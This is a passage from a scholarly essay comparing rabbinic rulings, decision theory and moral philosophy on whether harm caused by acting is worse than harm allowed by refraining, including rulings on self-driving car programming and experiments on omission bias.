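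The Hazon Ish then saw a reason against deflecting the arrow. A person who deflects it kills directly, whereas travellers who hand someone over leave the killing to others. He left the question unresolved, but Yitzchak Zilberstein, an Israeli authority, read him as permitting the deflection. An abridged translation on Sefaria gives only the argument in favour. The Hebrew is more tentative than either Zilberstein's reading or the translation. The Hazon Ish introduces the case as something to consider, and says "perhaps" both when he distinguishes it from handing a person over and when he concludes that people should minimise the loss.

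Aaron Enker, a law professor whom Frimer quotes, thought that the distinction separated the act from its unavoidable results. If deflecting an arrow counts as a rescue no matter whom it then hits, one could deflect it into a crowd to save a single person, which the Hazon Ish surely did not mean. Enker suggested that the Hazon Ish was really moved by the emergency, because someone who reacts almost by instinct does not kill in cold blood, even though the victim still dies.

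Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority in Jerusalem, also found the distinction hard to accept, because killing a person by one's own force is murder whatever the motive. He considered whether the Hazon Ish meant a case in which the one person would have died too, but the text rules that out. He also wondered whether the rescuer might hold a shield over the crowd, so that the arrow would bounce off and kill the other person only indirectly, but he left this idea open as well.

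Using a shield resembles blocking a flood. Under an old rule, a farmer may block floodwater before it enters his field, even though it will run into his neighbour's, but once it has entered he may not divert it there. Meir Auerbach, a nineteenth-century authority, explained that the farmer may protect his own property but may not act on the harmful thing. By that test, a person may use a shield but may not deflect the arrow.

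Avraham Zvi Perlmutter, a Polish rabbi, thought the rule depended instead on whether the danger had already arrived. He discussed a killer aiming at a man who has another man standing behind him. Meir Auerbach would let the man in front step aside. Perlmutter at first agreed, but then argued that the man in front was already in danger, so perhaps he may not step aside and expose the man behind him. On this view, raising a shield may no longer be permitted once the archer has shot.

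### Do numbers matter?

Eliezer Waldenberg (1915–2006), a rabbinical judge in Jerusalem, answered the Hazon Ish firmly. He held that a driver who suddenly finds people in front of him must not reverse into someone behind, even if that is the only way to save them. He relied on the students of Rabbenu Yonah and argued that their principle applies equally when the choice is between other people's lives. He wrote that when an act is certain to kill, there is no difference between one person and many. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach likewise forbade a driver to turn the wheel.

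Waldenberg's proof has a gap, because the students of Rabbenu Yonah were discussing one life against one. The claim that nobody knows whose life is worth more is less plausible when there are five people on one side. Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Mandatory Palestine, offered an argument that could fill this gap. He said that the belief that many lives outweigh one is a common-sense estimate, and that a court may not put anyone to death on an estimate, however strong, because this particular person might be worth as much as all the others.

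Kook let numbers count when nobody had to kill, so he held that rescuers who can reach only one of two groups should choose the larger. He even thought that a man about to be thrown onto several babies might have to give up his life, although he left the question for further study. His view is therefore stricter than a tie-breaker, because he forbids the killing even when the two sides look very unequal.

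Jachter (2021) supports the ban by arguing that if a bystander could be killed to save many, a doctor could kill a healthy patient who came for a check-up and use the organs to save five others. This is a good objection to simply counting lives. It is weaker against the Hazon Ish, who could reply that the doctor needs the patient's death to save the others, whereas deflecting the arrow would save the many even if nobody stood on the other side.

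Rescuers faced a choice of this kind during the 1982 Lebanon war, when an explosion brought down an Israeli military headquarters in Tyre. Soldiers were trapped alive on the upper floors, and a larger number on the lower floors. Heavy machinery could reach the lower floors in time but would kill the men above. The authorities consulted Shaul Yisraeli, who ruled it "absolutely forbidden to save even the many and the prominent" by killing, even indirectly, someone who would otherwise live. According to Jachter, the rescuers saved the soldiers on the upper floors and did not reach the others in time.

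Zilberstein, who relied on the Hazon Ish, would have allowed the machinery. Dichovsky replied that the two cases differ, because one movement of the arrow both kills and saves, whereas the machines would kill first and might never reach anyone. He also noted that the authorities disagree about the Hazon Ish's case, and said that in so grave a matter "sit and do not act is preferable". Dichovsky uses the maxim to settle a doubt about the law itself. That makes sense if wrongly killing is worse than wrongly failing to rescue, but Zilberstein's side disputes this.

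Authorities also disagree about whether innocent people may be killed to stop a terrorist attack. Netanel Auerbach quotes a report that Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a leading Israeli authority, allowed forces to kill a hostage along with the attackers, as an act of rescue. Yaakov Weiner extended this to shooting down a hijacked airliner on its way to destroy a neighbourhood. J. David Bleich, an American scholar of Jewish law, would not have allowed anyone to shoot down the plane that hit the Pentagon in 2001, because even the last moments of the passengers' lives count. Jachter thinks Bleich is applying the rules for private people to a war, in which a government may risk some citizens to defend the country.

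Yaakov Medan disagrees with Waldenberg and argues from common sense that one should kill one person to save five. Such reasoning carries weight in halakha. Rabba cited no verse for his argument, and the Talmud sometimes asks why a verse is needed when reason is enough. One objection is that the travellers must all die rather than hand over one of their number, but Medan answers that their case applies only in wartime. Jachter replies that Karo ruled out this use of reasoning by holding that the ban on killing applies even where Rabba's argument does not.

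Avraham answers the objection similarly. Following Maimonides, he places the rule about the travellers among the laws of sanctifying God's name, and he sees it as a public refusal to give in to terror. On this reading, the rule would not apply to accidents or medicine. He calls it outrageous to forbid doctors to separate conjoined twins when both will otherwise die. But the rule's position in Maimonides' code is weak evidence, because the same chapter contains the general duty to die rather than commit murder, and few people would confine that duty to acts of public defiance.

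### Programming a car

The driving instructor's question is now asked about self-driving cars. Yona Reiss, who heads the rabbinical court in Chicago, sees no objection to such cars in general. He compares them to smallpox inoculation, which the nineteenth-century commentary *Tiferet Yisrael* permitted even though it estimated a one-in-a-thousand risk of catching the disease from the inoculation. Avraham agrees that approval should not wait for an answer to the dilemma, since human drivers are allowed to drive without one. But he worries that every car will repeat the same mistake, whereas people make different ones.

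A driver differs from the bystander in the arrow case because he set the car in motion. Reiss argues that an archer who regrets his shot may be obliged to deflect it, killing one person instead of five. Bleich says even the archer must do nothing. He cites a discussion of someone who sticks dough to an oven wall on the Sabbath. Removing it breaks a rabbinic ban, while leaving it until a crust forms breaks the Torah's ban on baking. Tosafot considered that someone who obeys the rabbis and leaves the dough there might not be liable for baking. Jachter points out that the Talmud in the end tells him to remove the dough, and that a rule about dough may not carry over to murder.

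Bleich nevertheless allows engineers to program a car in advance to save the most lives. Jachter explains that Bleich relies on the rule about floods, which Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century Polish authority, included in his code. Ezekiel Landau later extended the rule to a third party who acts on someone else's behalf. Bleich compares the programmer to a farmer who builds a barrier before the water comes.

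Yosef Sprung and colleagues, who work at an institute that Weiss leads, reach the same conclusion. They argue that a programmer only improves everyone's chances of survival and never chooses between actual people. Yehoshua Flug of Yeshiva University adds that the programming happens before the dilemma arises, so it is not killing with one's own hands.

Reiss doubts that a rule about flooded fields can decide who lives and who dies. He also offers a closer comparison, in which a farmer builds a system that diverts water into his neighbour's field once it has entered his own. The farmer may not divert the water himself by then, so he should not be allowed to build a machine that does it for him. A programmer who sets a car to swerve into a bystander has likewise built a machine to do what he may not do himself.

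Reiss's comparison fits the software better than Bleich's barrier. The barrier keeps the danger from arriving, whereas the car swerves only once people are already in its path. Bleich could answer that nobody is yet in danger when the programmer writes the code. But a human driver could also decide before setting out that he would always swerve towards the smaller group, and Bleich would still forbid him to turn the wheel. Avraham holds the programmer and the driver to the same rules. Enker's defence of the Hazon Ish does not help the programmer either, because he is not acting on instinct when he writes the code.

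Bleich says engineers may not program a car to drive off a cliff and kill its occupant to avoid a bus full of people. He cites the ban on suicide and Rabbi Akiva's ruling that one's own life comes first. Avraham mentions a survey in which about 80 per cent of people wanted cars to save the larger number, though almost nobody wanted to ride in a car that would kill its own passenger to do so.

Jachter concludes from Tosafot that a human driver on a straight road may keep going and hit a pedestrian if the only alternative is to drive off the road to his own death. On a bend, the choice between lives is the same, but the driver must go off the road and die because he would have to turn the wheel to hit the pedestrian. When software steers the car continuously, it is hard to say which course would count as sitting and not acting.

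In 2019, the law committee of Conservative Judaism voted 18 to 0 to approve a responsum by Daniel Nevins, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. Nevins concluded, in his own summary, that machines may help people make and carry out decisions, but a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. A crash leaves no time to consult anyone, so in a self-driving car that responsibility would have to rest largely with the people who wrote and approved the program.

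## Is the preference for inaction a bias or a reasonable rule?

Rabbis who forbid a driver to turn the wheel rely on a preference that the Talmud states but barely argues for. When a reader asked Avraham for the reasoning behind it, he replied that a person needs a reason to act but not to refrain. If the reasons for and against an act are equally strong, nothing justifies the act, so the law requires the person to refrain. If there are no reasons on either side, staying passive is only recommended.

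Another reader objected that acting and refraining are the same decision. A driver who considers turning the wheel and doesn't has chosen what happens next, including the harm. This objection works against anyone who thinks that refraining carries no responsibility, but Avraham only needs a way to break a tie. A coin toss would also break it, so he needs a further reason to prefer inaction.

Sam Juni, a professor who joined the discussion, suggested that inaction has a practical advantage. The harm from an act seems certain, whereas something may still prevent the harm from inaction. Avraham answered that, by the same reasoning, inaction forgoes good outcomes. Juni's point fits some cases, such as the travellers whose attackers might relent. But in those cases the two harms are not equally likely, and a person who refrains is choosing the smaller expected loss.

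### Does inaction carry any weight?

In *On 'Midrashic Conservatism' and the Status of Default Rules*, a correspondent asks Avraham whether the maxim has any force of its own. Avraham compares it with the rule that whoever holds disputed money keeps it unless the claimant has proof. Slight evidence is not enough to take the money from the holder, because the rule is meant to promote stability and discourage baseless claims. Avraham finds no similar purpose behind "sit and do not act", so he concludes that any reason to act, however small, overrides it. In a footnote he admits that his own reason for preferring inaction is close to a bare legal intuition.

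The correspondent raised the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would leave the lever alone, although the choice between five deaths and one is not evenly balanced. Avraham suggests that if every life has infinite value, five lives are worth no more than one. But by that reasoning, rescuers who could reach only one of two groups would have no reason to choose the larger, though Kook said they should. Avraham also supposes that he would divert the trolley to save a million people.

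He also suggests that a bystander who pulls the lever commits murder, and that this should be weighed in the decision. This is the better explanation, but it makes the ban on murder the reason not to pull the lever, so the preference for inaction adds nothing.

### Bewley's inertia rule

In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a formal version of the idea that change needs a reason. He built on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. *Knightian Decision Theory* drops the standard assumption that a person can rank any two options, and adds an assumption of inertia, under which people keep the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

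Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state the rule exactly. Let C be the set of probability distributions that a person accepts as possible, g the status quo and f the alternative. EU is expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The person chooses f only if

EU(f, p) > EU(g, p) for every p in C.

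Suppose the status quo is worth 50 points whatever happens, while the alternative is worth 100 in good conditions and 20 in bad ones. If the probability of good conditions is p, the alternative has an expected value of 20 + 80p. Someone who thinks that p lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 gets an expected value between 44 and 76. Because 44 is less than 50, they keep the status quo. If they learn enough to narrow p to between 0.4 and 0.6, the range becomes 52 to 68 and they switch to the alternative.

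With the wider range, a person who already had the riskier option would keep it instead, since 50 is less than 76. The rule therefore favors whatever a person starts with. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) defends this as caution, because someone who may not gain from a change has little reason to make it. Inertia also prevents a series of choices that contradict one another.

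Bewley was writing about economic choice and did not make the comparison with halakha, but it exposes a gap in Avraham's account. Adding one point to the alternative in both conditions raises its range to between 45 and 77, and the person still stays put, whereas one extra point would settle a true draw. Similarly, if two commands cannot be compared, rather than being equal, a small consideration may not decide between them. Inaction could then be preferred in a wide range of cases without having any weight of its own.

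However, being unable to compare two options is not in itself a reason to stay put. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a looser rule, under which an option is acceptable if at least one probability distribution supports it, so the person in the example could stay or switch. Inertia has to be assumed separately, as does Avraham's preference for inaction. The two assumptions also favour different things, since Bewley's investor has a position to keep, whereas the priest who stops after one application of the mixed blood is not preserving anything.

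Inertia can also go too far. Echenique and colleagues model people who switch only if the worst case for a new option beats the best case for the old one. Suppose the old option is worth between 44 and 76, depending on conditions, and the new one is always worth ten points more, or between 54 and 86. Under Bewley's rule, people would switch. In this model they stay, because 54 is less than 76, even though the new option would be better whatever happened.

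### Three readings of the maxim

Avraham treats the maxim as a tie-breaker, but it could also mean that an active breach counts for more than a passive one, or that an active breach is never allowed. Suppose the active breach has severity *a* and the passive breach has severity *b*. On the tie-breaker reading, the maxim applies only if *a* and *b* are equal or nobody can compare them. On the weight reading, an active breach counts *k* times as much, with *k* greater than 1, so a person should refrain unless *b* exceeds *k* × *a*. On the constraint reading, a person should refrain however large *b* is. The table uses illustrative values of 10 for *a* and 2 for *k*, since no halakhic source assigns numbers to breaches.

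| Cost of the passive breach | Tie-breaker | Weight | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| 15 | Act | Refrain | Refrain |
| 50 | Act | Act | Refrain |

If the bans on adding and diminishing, which share a verse, are equally serious, the mixed blood belongs in the top row and all three readings give Rabbi Yehoshua's answer. We therefore can't tell from the maxim's classic source which reading is right. The commentators' harder version, in which applying the blood only once would leave the burnt offering invalid, helps more. Eidels thought that Rabbi Yehoshua would then act, which fits a tie-breaker or a weight, while Isaac of Karlin thought that he would still refuse, which is closer to a constraint.

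Waldenberg's ruling on the driver is a constraint on killing, because he saw no difference between one death and many when an act is certain to kill. Halakha has no such constraint on active breaches in general, since a positive commandment can override a prohibition.

Anyone who would refuse to kill one person to save five, but would kill one to save a million, is treating the preference for inaction as a weight. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism* describes the same structure in moral philosophy, in which a minimum ratio of benefit to harm can forbid killing one person to save three but permit killing one to save billions.

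### Omission bias in experiments

Psychologists have measured how much worse people consider harm from action than harm from inaction. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe a study they published in 1990. Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any figure below 10 in 10,000. Most subjects gave a figure well below 9. Among these subjects the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

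A parent who stops at 5 treats a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu, which corresponds to a *k* of 2. A parent who accepts no risk applies something like a constraint. Baron and Ritov discuss the possibility that people give acts more weight than omissions, and that some people give omissions none, but they don't link this to readings of a Talmudic maxim.

In one variation, subjects were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. Karo was stricter about the travellers, who may not hand over a companion even if he will die regardless. In another variation, from Ritov and Baron's 1990 paper *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, subjects became more reluctant when the vaccine endangered only a particular group of children, even though the overall risk was the same and no test was available to identify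 the group's members.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether these vaccine studies show either an omission or a bias. In a 1991 experiment unrelated to vaccines, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill and knows that the house salad dressing contains something the opponent is allergic to. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing as the opponent orders it. Ten of 33 subjects thought that recommending it was worse, none thought that silence was worse, and most saw no difference.

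The same researchers described a train heading for a fork with two men on one branch and three on the other. Most subjects thought switching the train towards the three was worse than letting it run into them. They were divided over whether switching it towards the two was better or worse than letting it run into them. Baron and Ritov note that someone who switches the train towards the larger group may seem to want an extra death, so the first result may reflect a judgment about motive.

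In most everyday choices, doing nothing also keeps things as they are, so a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), separated the two with stories in which things would change unless someone acted to stop it. Subjects still preferred inaction. When both options required an act, they showed no preference for the status quo. Later experiments, including some in the 1994 paper, found a separate preference for the status quo, so both tendencies seem to exist.

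*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) replicated earlier work on moral judgment and added questions about causality, intent and regret. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) then combined 49 effects from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. People judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions by 0.45 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. The difference was larger for judgments of wrongness and blame than for decisions.

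That last finding matters because the maxim tells people what to choose. If the only difference were that acts deserve more blame than omissions, a court would have reason to punish active breaches more severely, as the law of lashes does, but it would not follow that a person facing two breaches should choose the passive one.

Baron and Ritov call the preference a bias because it keeps people from achieving their own goals. This criticism fits a parent who wants the child to live but turns down the safer option. It does not fit Waldenberg's driver in the same way, because his goal is to obey a command not to kill rather than to minimise deaths.

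The experiments most directly challenge the weight reading, if it rests only on a feeling that active breaches are graver. People have the same feeling about vaccines, and it can lead them to choose the greater danger to their own child. The tie-breaker reading avoids this challenge because it never recommends the larger loss. A constraint on killing is vulnerable if its defenders appeal to intuition, but less so if they appeal, as Karo did, to a tradition that the sages received. Halakhic authorities have also not always shared the subjects' reluctance, and *Tiferet Yisrael* permitted smallpox inoculation despite its dangers.

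### Keeping a law unchanged

The distinction between inaction and the status quo also matters when someone invokes the maxim against legal change. Avraham's example is the Talmudic rule that women may not testify. Someone might argue that the sages excluded women because few women were educated or took part in commerce, and that the rule therefore no longer applies. If the sources do not settle whether that was the sages' reason, a traditionalist may say that "sit and do not act" requires leaving the rule alone.

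Avraham replies that keeping the rule against women's testimony can also do harm. If the argument for changing it is right, a court that turns women away may acquit a murderer or let a robber keep what he took. The court also has to act, by rejecting a witness and then giving judgment. Avraham suggests that the maxim could favour the change if it is really advice to play safe. He compares the situation to that of a people who have always worn swimsuits in Africa and then move to Scandinavia. They can claim to follow tradition either by still wearing swimsuits or by still dressing for the weather.

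A phrase in the tractate Gittin, "Shall we act merely because we reason so?", counts against Avraham's view. He applies it only to cases in which the reasoning is doubtful and there is a strong case for leaving things as they are. Otherwise, he says, nobody could ever interpret the law by reason. His reading is plausible, but it implies that a modest argument for change is sometimes not enough, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that any consideration defeats the maxim.

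One of Avraham's readers argued that a community can make a change later but may be unable to undo one it made in haste. Avraham regards this as an argument about stability, which he would leave to a Sanhedrin, the ancient supreme court. Without one, he thinks a rabbi must follow his own conclusion about what Torah law requires. Avraham gives stability more weight in rabbinic law, which only a greater court may change.

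The reader's argument also omits a drawback of deferring to existing policy. The economist Charles Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that do so may never learn whether an innovation would have worked. He is writing about public policy, but a court that never hears women's testimony likewise learns little about how reliable it would be.

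### Killing, letting die and sitting still

Philosophers have their own version of the distinction between active and passive breaches. In 1984, the British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished between starting a sequence of events that kills someone and letting such a sequence run its course. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, retell her case of a driver hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. The only path is narrow, and someone walking on it cannot get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver may not run the walker over, although he may leave one person to drown to save five others. Kook drew the same line when he allowed rescuers to choose the larger group but not to kill someone to save it.

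Foot also thought that having someone killed is morally the same as killing them. The Hazon Ish hesitated over the arrow because travellers who hand someone over leave the killing to others. If Foot is right, that difference is a weaker reason to hesitate.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should do almost nothing. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. The different person born as a result will cause some fatal accidents, prevent others, and change who is born in later generations. Over time the trip leads to many deaths and saves many lives, and nobody can predict whose.

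They imagine a pair of magic dice to show why the lives saved do not make up for the deaths. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls gets a dollar either way. People who believe in a constraint on doing harm would refuse to roll. But driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, because the trip could also save or kill someone, and the driver gets groceries instead of a dollar.

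The argument also requires that doing good, unlike doing harm, count for no more than allowing it to happen. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this with a case in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or leave it for someone else, who will use it to save five. You should leave it, so saving a life yourself counts for no more than allowing someone else to save one.

Suppose, in the notation of the three readings rather than theirs, that going out and staying in each lead to *H* expected deaths and equal benefits. If deaths a person causes count *k* times as much as deaths a person allows, going out is worse by (*k* − 1) × *H*. Because *H* grows with every generation, this difference far outweighs anything the trip could achieve.

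MacAskill and Mogensen do not recommend this way of life, and they count the result against the theories that imply it. They also concede that keeping still sometimes counts as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have killed them. The sages treated the person in the tree and the wearer of wool and linen similarly. MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way to avoid the result, which the published version of *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) keeps, is to devote one's life to improving the distant future, so that the expected long-term good can justify acting.

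The argument is an objection to moral theories, not to halakha, and it does not apply to the maxim in its original form. The maxim applies only when a person will breach a command whether they act or not, and going shopping ordinarily breaches none. A person who sat still all day would soon breach several commands, including those to blow the shofar and to rescue a neighbour.

This protection comes from the maxim's narrow scope, not from reading it as a mere tie-breaker. If people applied a tie-breaker favoring inaction to every choice, unknowable long-term effects could make all their options impossible to compare, and they would never act. Bewley's rule would have a similar effect on someone who accepted a wide enough range of probabilities.

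Waldenberg's constraint on killing is more vulnerable, because the ban on murder applies all the time. He could answer that he was discussing acts that are certain to kill. But a ban on murder that ignored every lesser risk would permit much recklessness, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that no fixed probability cut-off works, because someone who ignores any risk below it would ignore a risk of killing a million people as readily as an equal risk of killing one.

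A more promising reply is that a trip to the shops does not raise any particular person's risk of death, since it is as likely to save them as to kill them. Unruh (2023) defends an answer of this kind in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. MacAskill and Mogensen reject it because of a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an onboard AI. The AI will not let the ambulance stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the purchase improves everyone's chances of survival, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to run such an ambulance.

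Sprung and his colleagues defended the programming of self-driving cars by arguing that it improves everyone's chances of survival. If that argument is sound, Kamm's ambulance is permissible too, and the same reasoning can be used to answer the paralysis argument. Anyone who would ban the ambulance needs another justification for driving to the shops.
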